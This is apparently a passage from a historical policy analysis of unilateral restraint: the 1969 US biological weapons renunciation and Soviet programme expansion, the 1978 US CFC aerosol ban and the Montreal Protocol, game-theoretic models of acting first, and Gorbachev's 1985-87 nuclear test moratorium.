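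The reasons for the Soviet change are less clear. On the day the Soviet draft appeared, Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff called it a "substantial shift" in a memorandum to Kissinger, *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*. Guhin thought Moscow was assuming, among other things, that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol. The Soviet ambassador had hinted as much. If so, the Soviet government was responding partly to Nixon's promise about the Protocol, and could have done so without believing that he had closed the weapons programme. Bidgood and Revill add that the Soviet quarrel with China and the expense of the arms race made better relations with Washington more attractive. Several scholars think both governments cared much more about the nuclear arms talks then under way.

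American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the text. On 5 August 1971, the United States and seven Soviet-bloc countries submitted drafts that were identical except for the title, according to the Office of the Historian's note to the *Draft Convention* (1971). The next day, *Germ warfare pact nearer* (*Press*, 1971) reported that the United States had already begun eliminating its stocks.

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and transfer of biological weapons. The two powers dropped a ban on research that the British had wanted, as Leitenberg (2014) told a congressional committee in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

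The convention does not provide for routine inspections. Leitenberg testified that the British draft had included on-site verification and that the two powers removed it. But Kissinger told Nixon in his memorandum that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification and that both relied on complaints to the United Nations. He wrote that effective inspections would be extraordinarily intrusive for both the United States and the Soviet Union. Every agency thought a complaint system was the only one attainable and would be adequate because the weapons were of doubtful use.

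### The expansion of the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s. Leitenberg dates the leadership's approval of the program's expansion to the end of 1971, after the identical drafts but before the signing. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates it only to between 1969 and 1971.

The Soviet programme that followed employed tens of thousands of people at its peak and had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. At least seven or eight plants stood ready to begin production if war with the United States seemed likely, and together they could have made thousands of tons of agent within a year. Scientists used then-new genetic engineering techniques to try to make bacteria and viruses deadlier or harder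 to treat, and they created anthrax that resisted antibiotics.

This expansion does not prove that Soviet leaders disbelieved Nixon, because they had reasons to expand in either case. They would have wanted to keep up if they thought the United States was cheating, and they might have seen a chance to get ahead if they thought it had stopped. Zilinskas describes another motive, which had little to do with American conduct. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists who wanted to bring genetic engineering into the country learned to "play the military card" to win support for it.

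The most direct testimony about whether the Soviet military believed the United States comes from Sergei Rogov, director of Moscow's Institute of USA and Canada Studies, in an interview that Leitenberg and Zilinskas cite. Rogov said the military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. In the earlier arithmetic, such an officer assumes that a cheating United States would burn the same stocks, publish the same papers and invite the same minister as an honest one. If he began 40% confident that the renunciation was genuine, he would still be 40% confident after seeing all three.

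The Soviet officials who ran the secret programme had a particular reason to think this way. From 1972 their own government was expanding its biological arsenal despite having signed a ban on such weapons, so they knew another government could do the same.

Rogov was speaking many years later about other people's beliefs, and the Soviet military's own assessments remain secret. According to Zilinskas, so do all other Soviet documents from the time about the offensive programme. Former Biopreparat employees have described the work in detail, but even its managers lacked the clearance to know why the leadership had ordered it. Historians have no record of Soviet reactions to Nixon comparable to the American minutes of 1958.

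Leitenberg reports that Soviet intelligence never found an American offensive biological weapons programme between 1971 and 1992, yet the Soviet Union continued its own programme throughout that period. Either the Soviet officials who suspected American cheating did not need evidence, or the Soviet programme never depended on that suspicion.

### The American deception operation

After the renunciation in November 1969, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. They had been trying to mislead Soviet scientists about American chemical and biological research since 1965. Other government agencies did not know about the messages. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year.

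The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff brought the operation to wider attention in *Polyakov's Run* (2000), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He identified Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, as one of the channels. If Soviet leaders believed the messages, they had what looked like secret proof that Nixon's public renunciation was a fraud. Intelligence officers tend to trust secret information more than a press release or a guided tour, because the other government seems to have tried to hide it.

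The dates fit if Leitenberg is right that the leadership approved the expansion at the end of 1971, since the false messages would have reached Moscow shortly before. But nobody has found a document linking the two, and Leitenberg's published judgments differ. In their book, he and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" and suggest that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), in the *Bangor Daily News*, quotes them as writing that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

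Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, former foreign ministry officials and senior scientists from the programme. The two judgments could both be right if the false messages encouraged more work on anthrax in a programme that Moscow would have expanded anyway. Leitenberg also obtained Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 that never mention the deception, but officials writing fifteen years later had little reason to discuss their predecessors' motives.

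### What the treaty concealed

The United States gave up its biological weapons, the Soviet Union adopted the American position on a treaty banning them, and both countries signed it in 1972. The Soviet government was secretly developing biological weapons, though to an outsider at the time Nixon's act would have looked like a model of successful restraint. Soviet diplomats could agree to the ban without the Soviet military believing that the United States had renounced its weapons, because the treaty did not require the Soviet Union to allow inspections.

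Western governments learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme slowly. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The United States still had little intelligence on the programme until October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet research facility defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and agreed that September to open military biological sites to visits, but Russian negotiators stalled over the details until the talks ended in 1996.

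American officials thought biological weapons were of little use. That opinion made it easy for Nixon to give the weapons up, and it was partly why the officials later accepted a treaty without inspections. Soviet planners evidently valued the weapons more highly, but the West did not learn how much until a defector revealed it seventeen years after the treaty was signed.

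## The US ban on CFC aerosols in 1978

When the United States banned most spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), it hoped other governments would follow, mostly those of its allies in Western Europe. But these allies' chemical companies competed with American ones, and their officials had to judge whether the Americans were sincere, much as Soviet officials had after Nixon renounced biological weapons. They could at least confirm that the ban was real, because anyone could buy an American spray can and test its contents.

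### From a chemistry paper to a federal rule

CFCs do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, which made them useful in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and the cleaning of electronic parts. They are also so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that the gases drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, then loses that atom in another reaction and can start again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer, and officials in the 1970s assumed that losing 1% of the ozone would let in about 2% more of this radiation.

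American shoppers and companies began turning away from CFC sprays before the federal government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. This put at risk as much as a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the world's largest producer (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Oregon banned CFC sprays, New York required warning labels, and legislators introduced bills in about a dozen states. The share of American aerosol products using CFCs fell from 50% in 1974 to 29% in 1977, partly because of a recession, according to *International Regime Formation*, Rowlands's thesis on ozone and climate diplomacy.

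DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but argued in advertisements that there was time to wait for that research. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. The next year, Congress decided that the government need not wait for certainty. It allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance the agency could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Senate testimony by Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation in the later ozone negotiations.

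In March 1978 the EPA and two other agencies ordered an end to CFC propellants in "non-essential" sprays such as deodorants, hair sprays and household cleaners. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) lists the deadlines. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October 1978, and manufacturers had to stop filling cans with them on 15 December. After 15 April 1979 nobody could ship remaining stock across state lines, though shops could sell what they had. The agencies exempted some inhaled medicines, contraceptive foams, certain insecticides, and sprays for electrical equipment and aircraft maintenance. Companies could also keep using CFCs in cans as solvents or active ingredients, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The rule did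 not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foams.

By the time the American rule took effect, Sweden had set its own ban to begin on 30 June 1979. Norway and Canada followed. These countries could do little for the ozone layer by themselves. Sweden filled about 12.5 million aerosol cans of all kinds in 1977, while the United States filled 2.15 billion. A Swedish ban made sense mainly as a response to Swedish opinion or as an example to others, and it cost Sweden little because the country was not a major CFC producer.

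### What the ban cost

The government banned the use of CFCs that the country could most easily do without. Companies could already replace CFCs in sprays with cheaper hydrocarbons, such as propane and butane, or with a mechanical pump. Rowlands cites an estimate that the cheaper propellants saved $165 million in 1983 alone. Refrigeration used about 28% of American CFC production in the early 1970s, and the industry knew of no suitable replacement for most of it. According to a Commerce Department study, a nearly total ban on CFCs from 1978 could have eliminated the jobs or cut the hours of more than 466,000 refrigeration workers.

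Maxwell and Briscoe report that American CFC producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. Their factories could then make more CFCs than they could sell, which kept prices flat in real terms for over a decade. European producers, meanwhile, kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

Some of this loss would have happened without the ban, because customers were already buying fewer CFC sprays. EPA figures show that CFC emissions from American sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41% before any federal rule applied. To estimate what the government had given up, a foreign analyst should have counted only the sales that would have continued without the ban.

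The ban was therefore only weak evidence to European officials that Washington believed in the hazard. Even a government that doubted the science might have banned sprays, since voters were worried and the substitute was cheap. A ban on CFCs in refrigerators would have been much stronger evidence.

The ban was better evidence about whether the US had commercial motives, at least for anyone who looked at DuPont's accounts. A government trying to enrich its chemical industry would be unlikely to start by giving foreign competitors part of that industry's market. Maxwell and Briscoe add that the rules came too quickly for DuPont to start selling its own less harmful propellant.

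### How Europeans read the ban

Many Europeans nevertheless suspected a commercial motive. Earlier in the 1970s, American scientists had warned that supersonic airliners might damage the ozone layer. The United States then abandoned its own supersonic airliner and gave the British and French Concorde only limited landing rights. British and French officials suspected that ozone was a pretext for holding back Concorde, and according to a study that Rowlands quotes, they resented what they saw as American "environmental neocolonialism". A few years later, the United States was telling them that their chemical industries had to make sacrifices to protect the ozone layer.

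The best evidence from the time comes from interviews that Thomas Gladwin, Judith Ugelow and Ingo Walter of New York University conducted for a paper in Siebert's *Global Environmental Resources* (1982). They spoke with executives at European CFC producers and at makers of sprays, foams and cooling equipment. They agreed to keep the companies' names secret, so the answers are closer to private records than to public statements. Executives in almost all the industries thought the EPA had been too impulsive. British representatives were especially critical, partly because many thought the ozone theory was wrong. One executive suggested that CFCs might offset the effects of other chemicals on the ozone layer.

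Aerosol companies in Britain, France, the Netherlands and West Germany were preparing products much like the new American ones. They expected Europe to adopt American rules eventually, as it often had before. They could analyse the reformulated American cans in their own laboratories, and they had noticed that the new propellants were cheaper. French executives insisted that French women would never accept inferior perfume sprays, but according to an industry rumour, the largest French aerosol producer was already prepared to switch. These companies had learned from the ban that replacing CFCs was practical, whether or not they believed CFCs were dangerous.

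The views of company executives matter because European governments relied on them. Benedick told the Senate that executives often served on official delegations, and that his team once came across an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Benedick was the Europeans' main opponent in the talks and had reason to stress such ties, but Rowlands, drawing on European scholarship, also finds that British and French policy closely followed the interests of each country's chemical companies.

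Those interests differed from American ones. In 1976 sprays accounted for 73% of the European Community's sales of the two main CFCs, against about half in the United States, so a spray ban would have eliminated a much larger share of European sales. European companies also exported a larger share of what they made. Rowlands cites a British minister who opposed a spray ban in 1975 partly because it would hurt the country's trade balance. A European government could therefore have agreed with the US government about the science and still found the same ban too expensive.

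### Europe's answer and the American retreat

In 1977, West Germany's aerosol industry agreed with its government to cut its CFC use to 30% below the 1975 level by the end of 1979. West Germany wanted strong rules for the whole European Community, but the member states had to agree unanimously, and Britain and France blocked any regulation until 1980. On 26 March of that year, the EEC Council's *Decision 1980/372* (1980) required members to ensure that their industries added no capacity for making the two main CFCs and cut the use of these CFCs in sprays by at least 30% from 1976 levels by the end of 1981.

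The decision was milder than it looked. European sales of CFCs for sprays had already fallen by more than 28% from 1976, mostly because of West Germany, so the Community had less than two percentage points left to cut. The limit on capacity also left room for growth. As late as 1985, European factories were running at about two-thirds of capacity and could have raised production by half without exceeding the limit. The Community had still taken a comparable step, which counts as modest reciprocation. But the interviews suggest that its aerosol companies were moving away from CFCs because of expected regulation and cheaper propellants, and they give no sign of new trust in the United States.

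The American government was meanwhile losing interest. In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences raised its estimate of eventual ozone loss to about 16%, the EPA proposed to extend its rules beyond sprays. DuPont and other companies formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to stop the proposal. The academy's reports of 1982 and 1983 then helped the companies by lowering the estimate to between 2% and 4%, as did the new Reagan administration's dislike of regulation. Anne Gorsuch, Reagan's choice to run the EPA, dismissed ozone depletion as another environmental scare.

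Companies had been looking for substitutes for the uses where CFCs were harder to replace because they expected further rules. When such rules came to seem less likely, DuPont and its British counterpart, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), stopped their research. ICI's chief executive later told a parliamentary committee that continuing would have meant working "in a complete commercial vacuum".

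Any Europeans who had suspected in 1978 that Washington would restrict CFCs only where it was easy could now feel vindicated. A foreign observer with the same suspicion about AI could feel vindicated by a government that banned only the uses its companies would hardly miss. The retreat also had a good-faith reason, because the scientific estimates had fallen. The ban itself contributed to the complacency. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, credits it with levelling off world CFC emissions for several years, and Rowlands argues that the decline in CFC use strengthened a growing view that the problem was going away.

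### The deadlock over a treaty

In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a worldwide ban on non-essential CFC sprays. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on Benedick's 1991 book of the same name, says they pointed out that their own experience had shown the alternatives were practical and affordable. The European Community preferred a limit on production capacity. Each side wanted the treaty to adopt its own existing policy. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set up cooperation on ozone research but did not limit CFCs.

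The American proposal could not show that Washington was sincere, because the United States had already paid for its own aerosol ban and a global one would cost it nothing more. American companies might even profit by selling their alternatives in Europe. The European proposal suited its sponsors just as well, since their factories had spare capacity. At a workshop in Rome in May 1986, the two sides argued without reaching any agreement. According to a journalist quoted by Rowlands, the Europeans still thought the ozone threat was a hoax to help American companies capture the market.

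The deadlock eased when the Americans stopped insisting on their own policy. That summer, officials in Washington dropped the idea of a worldwide ban on particular uses because most countries would reject it, and proposed a limit on total emissions instead. Discussion at a second workshop, held in Virginia in September, also moved toward a total limit. European delegates were pleased, and Rowlands finds that they worried less that the Americans were after their markets.

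### What produced the Montreal Protocol

Formal negotiations began in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It committed industrial countries to halve their production and imports of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, in 1992. It also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

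The quarrel in Rome shows that the 1978 ban had not convinced the European Community that Washington was sincere. The ban did affect the treaty through American industry. It had left DuPont and other American producers with spare factories and low prices while their European competitors kept the aerosol market, and the American producers were determined not to let that happen again. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support for the protocol depended partly on assurances that the treaty would give European producers no advantage. As late as September 1987, the administration asked for a rule that would have delayed the treaty until every producing country had approved it. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that this was meant to protect American companies from producers that might not ratify.

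#### The ozone hole and the scientific assessment

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Benedick disputes the many popular accounts that treat this "ozone hole" as the cause of the treaty. He told the Senate that during the negotiations most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it didn't fit their models and might have had natural causes. Strong evidence that chlorine was responsible came about two weeks after the signing. This version suits Benedick's argument that the protocol was a decision taken before there was proof, but the dates support him. Maxwell and Briscoe think the hole still mattered politically, because it frightened the public in a way that a slow decline never could.

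The larger scientific effort was less dramatic but had more direct influence. From 1984, about 150 scientists from various countries worked on a joint assessment of the ozone layer. American scientists led it, but the European Commission and the West German research ministry were among the sponsors, which made the results harder for Europeans to dismiss as an American scheme. The models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed constant, but emissions were growing again. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists used similar models and found that continued growth would significantly reduce the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tried. The company's managers accepted their advice that production should not rise further.

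#### DuPont's change of position

In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy announced its support for a global limit on CFC growth, and DuPont then announced that it too had changed its position. DuPont said it was following the science, but it also had commercial reasons. The two main CFCs had made little money since the late 1970s. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were freely available, so only governments could create a market for the substitutes.

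European companies suspected that DuPont had secretly developed CFC substitutes and now wanted a treaty to force its customers to buy them. Benedick, quoted by Rowlands, calls this suspicion unfounded because DuPont had admitted to stopping its research in 1981. The Europeans were right, though, that DuPont stood to gain from a treaty. DuPont did not have to convince European producers that its motives were pure, because they would gain as well once they could sell their own substitutes.

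#### The threat of American rules

DuPont and its allies also had reason to prefer a treaty to domestic regulation. An environmental group had sued the EPA, which was now under a court order to regulate CFCs, and members of Congress were proposing laws. DuPont's environmental manager and the Alliance's director both thought that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. If they were right, a treaty was better for companies because it would also apply to their foreign competitors and would probably be milder.

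The prospect of new American rules also worried Europe, because the United States might act alone again and this time close its market to countries that did not follow. In February 1987 American officials threatened trade sanctions. The 1978 ban had restricted American companies and left foreign ones to profit, but a second unilateral act with import limits would have hurt foreign companies' sales too. European governments therefore had a reason to negotiate even if they did not believe American claims about ozone.

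The timing suggests that industry and trade mattered most in Europe. Britain and France held out until the summer of 1987. By then the ozone hole had been public knowledge for two years and the international assessment had been out for more than a year, but the American threat was only months old. Rowlands finds it unclear why Britain changed its position but thinks economics probably played a major part, since the government softened only after ICI gave up its total opposition to further cuts. The French position depended heavily on Atochem, although the government also wanted a greener reputation.

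Still, these causes are hard to separate. The science and the fear of an ozone hole prompted the lawsuits, the bills in Congress and DuPont's own review, so the commercial pressure would have been weaker without them. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. A single treaty is not enough to prove that, but the evidence for each of the three is much stronger than the evidence that the 1978 ban persuaded anyone of American sincerity.

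### The price of moving first

A treaty that requires equal percentage cuts can leave a country worse off for having acted early. Suppose two countries each use 100 units of CFCs, half of them in sprays, and replacing a unit costs $1 in sprays and $10 in other uses, such as refrigeration. One country bans CFC sprays on its own, which costs it $50 and halves its use to 50 units. A treaty then requires both countries to halve their current use. The first country must replace 25 of its remaining units at $10 each, for $250. The second can meet its target by replacing the 50 units in its sprays, for $50. If the first country had waited for the treaty, it would have paid $50 instead of $300.

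The outcome depends on the terms of the treaty:

| Treaty, after one country has banned sprays | Further cost to the first mover | Cost to the other country | Total use afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halve their current use | $250 | $50 | 75 |
| Both halve their use from before the ban | $0 | $50 | 100 |
| Both ban sprays | $0 | $50 | 100 |
| Both freeze their current use | $0 | $0 | 150 |

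The other country pays the same $50 under each of the first three treaties. Insisting on current use as the baseline saves it nothing directly but leaves its competitor with a much larger bill. The atmosphere also benefits, since total use ends at 75 units instead of 100. Moving first can therefore hurt the country that does it while helping everyone else.

Equal percentage cuts can also waste money. If the treaty begins with a 20% cut, the first mover must replace 10 units in hard uses at a cost of $100, while the other country replaces 20 units in sprays for $20 and still has 30 spray units left. Replacing 10 of those instead of the first mover's 10 units would have cost only $10. Hoel's *International Environment Conventions* makes the general point that uniform percentage cuts usually cost more than necessary because countries face different costs.

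The actual positions were close to this example. In 1988 sprays still accounted for 45% of European CFC use but only 4% of American use. The Community could make most of a 50% cut in sprays alone, while the United States would have to make almost all of it in other uses. European officials understood this advantage during the negotiations. Another American negotiator recalled in an oral history for ADST that Benedick spent most of his time at Montreal in a back room, arguing over the target year and the percentage.

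The United States gave somewhat better evidence of its motives by accepting the 1986 baseline than by proposing a global spray ban, because the baseline favoured its competitors. But DuPont hoped to profit from substitutes for the uses where CFCs were hard to replace, so a suspicious European could attribute this choice to self-interest too. The penalty was also probably smaller than the tenfold difference in the example, because once the treaty had guaranteed a market, companies found substitutes sooner and more cheaply than they had predicted.

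Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter had anticipated part of this problem. They argued that the United States had given other countries a "free ride" and given up bargaining power. The ban had used up the cheap cuts that it could have offered in exchange for European ones. Only expensive cuts were left, so it might have to secure foreign cooperation in some other way, such as through trade concessions. They suggested that the United States consider delaying any further unilateral steps until countries agreed on the problem. Their prediction about bargaining power was only half right. They expected pressure to backfire, but the threat of trade sanctions seems to have helped in 1987.

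### Economic models of acting alone

In Hoel (1991), *Global environmental problems*, when one country cuts pollution by more than its own interest requires, the other responds by cutting less. For example, suppose the benefit to each country of one more unit of cuts is 60 minus the total both have already made, and the cost of one more unit equals the number of units that country has already cut. If each country considers only its own interest, both cut 20 units, because at a total of 40 the next unit brings 20 and costs 20. If one country instead cuts 30 to set an example, the other's best choice falls to 15, where the next unit brings 15 and costs 15. The total rises from 40 to 45, so the other country's response offsets half of the 10 extra units.

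If the benefit of cutting another unit falls by *b* for each unit already cut, and the cost rises by *c*, the second country cancels a share *b*/(*b* + *c*) of the first country's extra cuts. In the example, both rates are 1, so the share is one half. If each unit of pollution always does the same harm, as Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter assumed for CFCs, *b* is zero and the second country does not react.

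Hoel also found that if the two countries negotiate afterward, the one that cut first bargains from a weaker position, and the agreement can leave total emissions higher than if it had waited. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, add the effects of trade on prices and incomes to the free riding that Hoel describes, and find that cuts by one group of countries can then lead others to cut as well.

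The 1978 ban does not fit Hoel's model very well. European use of CFCs in sprays fell in the following years, whereas the model predicts that European governments would have relaxed their efforts to limit CFCs. Something like Hoel's effect may have appeared later, when lower emissions made further rules seem less urgent on both sides of the Atlantic.

In Hoel's model, the second country learns nothing from the first. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, instead assumes that neither country initially knows the cost of cutting pollution, but that the cost is the same for both. One country then pays to find out. It wants the other to believe that cuts are cheap whether or not they are, so simply reporting a low cost is not credible. It can prove that the cost is low only by making cuts so large that a country with high costs would not be willing to make them.

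Suppose one country gains $30 if it convinces another that costs are low, and each unit it cuts beyond what its own interest requires costs it $1 if costs are low and $3 if they are high. Eleven extra units would cost a high-cost country $33, more than the $30 it could gain by deceiving the other. A low-cost country would pay only $11 and come out $19 ahead. When the other country sees the cuts, it therefore knows that its own costs are low too, and cuts more.

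Brandt uses American substitutes for CFCs as the classic example of costs that countries share. Brandt's model explains the European interviews better than a theory about trust does, because companies that thought the EPA was foolish still learned from American experience that spray cans could work without CFCs. But they could have learned this by taking an American can apart. Costs also differed between countries. A French tax on alcohol, which companies needed to make hydrocarbon sprays less flammable, raised the price of switching, and a British law required household hydrocarbons to have a smell, which made them unsuitable for perfume. The ban also did not show how much it would cost to replace CFCs in refrigerators, which the United States had not tried to do.

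A unilateral cut could also show that a country expects pollution to do it serious harm, as Brandt (2013) proposes in a later model. That expectation is closer to belief in the hazard, but a spray ban is less convincing evidence of it, because a government might accept the ban's low cost even if it expected little harm.

Brandt's earlier paper also offers a reason why countries that move first are so often disappointed. If several countries could act and each guesses how strongly the others would respond, the country with the highest guess is the most likely to go first, and that guess is probably too high. A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. People had anticipated a wave of foreign bans after 1978, but only a few countries, all small producers, adopted them.

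## The Soviet nuclear test moratorium of 1985 to 1987

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. The United States refused and carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet pause ended in February 1987. European governments had responded more to the American ban on CFC sprays, taking at least small steps of their own. Declassified papers show that many American officials thought the pause was mostly propaganda. Some scholars nevertheless believe that the Soviet Union gradually reduced Western distrust by keeping it up for so long.

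### A year and a half without Soviet tests

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. The next month, Moscow answered a private American group's proposal for a moratorium by saying it was ready to stop testing on 6 August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. On 10 June, Gorbachev proposed a joint halt in a letter to President Ronald Reagan. Secretary of State Shultz commented in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* that at first glance the letter contained nothing particularly new.

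Gorbachev then acted alone, writing to Reagan on 28 July that Soviet tests would stop on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He announced the decision publicly the next day. The Soviet diplomat Safronchuk (1985) circulated the public statement at the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. Gorbachev said he wanted to set a good example. The pause would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States stopped testing too.

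Gorbachev extended the pause even though the United States kept testing. He renewed it in January 1986 as part of a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* reported that the Soviet government declared itself free to resume testing in April, a day after an American test in Nevada. The government did not test, and in May Gorbachev renewed the pause during a television address about the Chernobyl accident. In August he extended it to 1 January 1987 and challenged Reagan to sign a test ban at a summit that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. He renewed it for the last time in January 1987, and Bidgood and Revill write that he upheld it until the United States tested in February.

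### Why American officials dismissed it

Many officials remembered how the Soviet Union had ended the earlier pause in 1961. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, later recalled that officials were determined "never to be taken in again". The White House made the same argument publicly in a December 1985 statement, which cited the Soviet resumption of testing as proof that nobody could count on moratoria to improve security (Reagan Library, 1985).

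Officials also believed that the Soviet Union had just finished the tests it needed. On 5 August Reagan told reporters that the Soviets "don't have any more to do" and that the United States could not catch up if it stopped as well, according to the transcript in the Reagan Library's *Administration Goals and Accomplishments* (1985). That month his staff drafted a reply to Gorbachev. One draft, in a folder of Matlock's papers, the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)*, complained that Moscow had apparently accelerated its testing. The version that Matlock prepared for Reagan's signature, in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (5)*, added that Moscow had apparently completed its "essential testing for 1985".

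If that was true, the Soviet Union gave up very little in the first five months of the pause. But the objection applied only to 1985. Gorbachev renewed the pause in January 1986, and by the following winter he had given up a full second year of tests.

Reagan's point about catching up concerned the different stages of the two countries' weapons programmes. The United States was developing a new generation of missiles and bombers, while the Soviet Union had nearly finished its own modernization and, by one expert's count, started only one new strategic programme in the 1980s. A joint halt might therefore have suited Moscow better, whatever Gorbachev intended. It is less certain how much a halt would have hurt American plans. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Moratorium* pointed out that the new MX and Trident missiles were advances mainly in accuracy, and that powerful warheads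 for them already existed.

Some officials suspected that Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence research programme. Reagan described SDI as non-nuclear, but American laboratories were also trying to use nuclear explosions to power X-ray beams that could destroy missiles. Time reported one such test in Nevada in December 1985. The suspicion had some basis. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet paper, prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit, on how test limits could hold back American work on beam weapons.

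American officials also objected to the lack of verification. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had signed but not ratified it, though both governments said they observed the limit. American officials thought the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it, and said they could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance. In August 1985 Sven Kraemer of the National Security Council staff complained that Moscow was proposing moratoria instead of resolving these doubts.

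Finally, officials disliked how Gorbachev had announced the pause. He gave Reagan one day's private notice, which Matlock later called "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". But the Americans behaved in much the same way, and each government made a real offer in a form that the other recognized as publicity. After receiving Gorbachev's letter, American officials hurried to publicize their own offer "as a counter to the Soviet ploy". A White House spokesman invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada with any instruments they chose (Reagan Library, 1985). The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

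The abruptness of the announcement probably mattered less than Matlock thought. Gorbachev also gave only one day's notice of his January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons, and several senior officials called it propaganda, but Reagan took it seriously. He wrote in his diary that if it was a publicity stunt, the Soviets would reveal that themselves, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and he was readier to give Gorbachev the benefit of the doubt on a proposal he already favored.

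### A refusal that did not depend on Soviet motives

The United States had decided against a test ban three years before Gorbachev's announcement. In a secret directive of August 1982, Reagan called nuclear testing "indispensable to a credible nuclear deterrent". He kept a complete ban as a long-term aim, but the United States would not resume negotiations on one until nuclear deterrence had become less essential. He raised doubts about verification, but added that a ban might favour the Soviet Union even if the Soviets complied.

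On 5 August 1985, reporters asked Reagan whether he would accept a permanent halt to testing once the United States had finished its own tests, and he said that would be fine. A Soviet analyst who believed him could have concluded that the only problem was timing. But under the 1982 directive, the United States would need to test for as long as it needed nuclear weapons.

On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev offered Reagan some on-site inspection, which Soviet governments had resisted for decades, if the United States joined the moratorium. He made the offer in a private letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* observed that this made it harder for the administration to dismiss as propaganda. Time reported that Reagan sent a "conciliatory" answer proposing that experts from both sides discuss verification. But in a directive of 23 December Reagan concluded that the United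 States would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, a reason that inspection could not remove.

The offer was vague, and the Americans had reason to ask whether inspectors could visit any suspicious site or only those Moscow chose. It still met part of their main public objection and led to talks about verification, but it did not bring a joint pause any closer. The American government would probably have kept testing even if it had been convinced of Gorbachev's good faith, so its refusal to reciprocate is poor evidence of what it believed about him.

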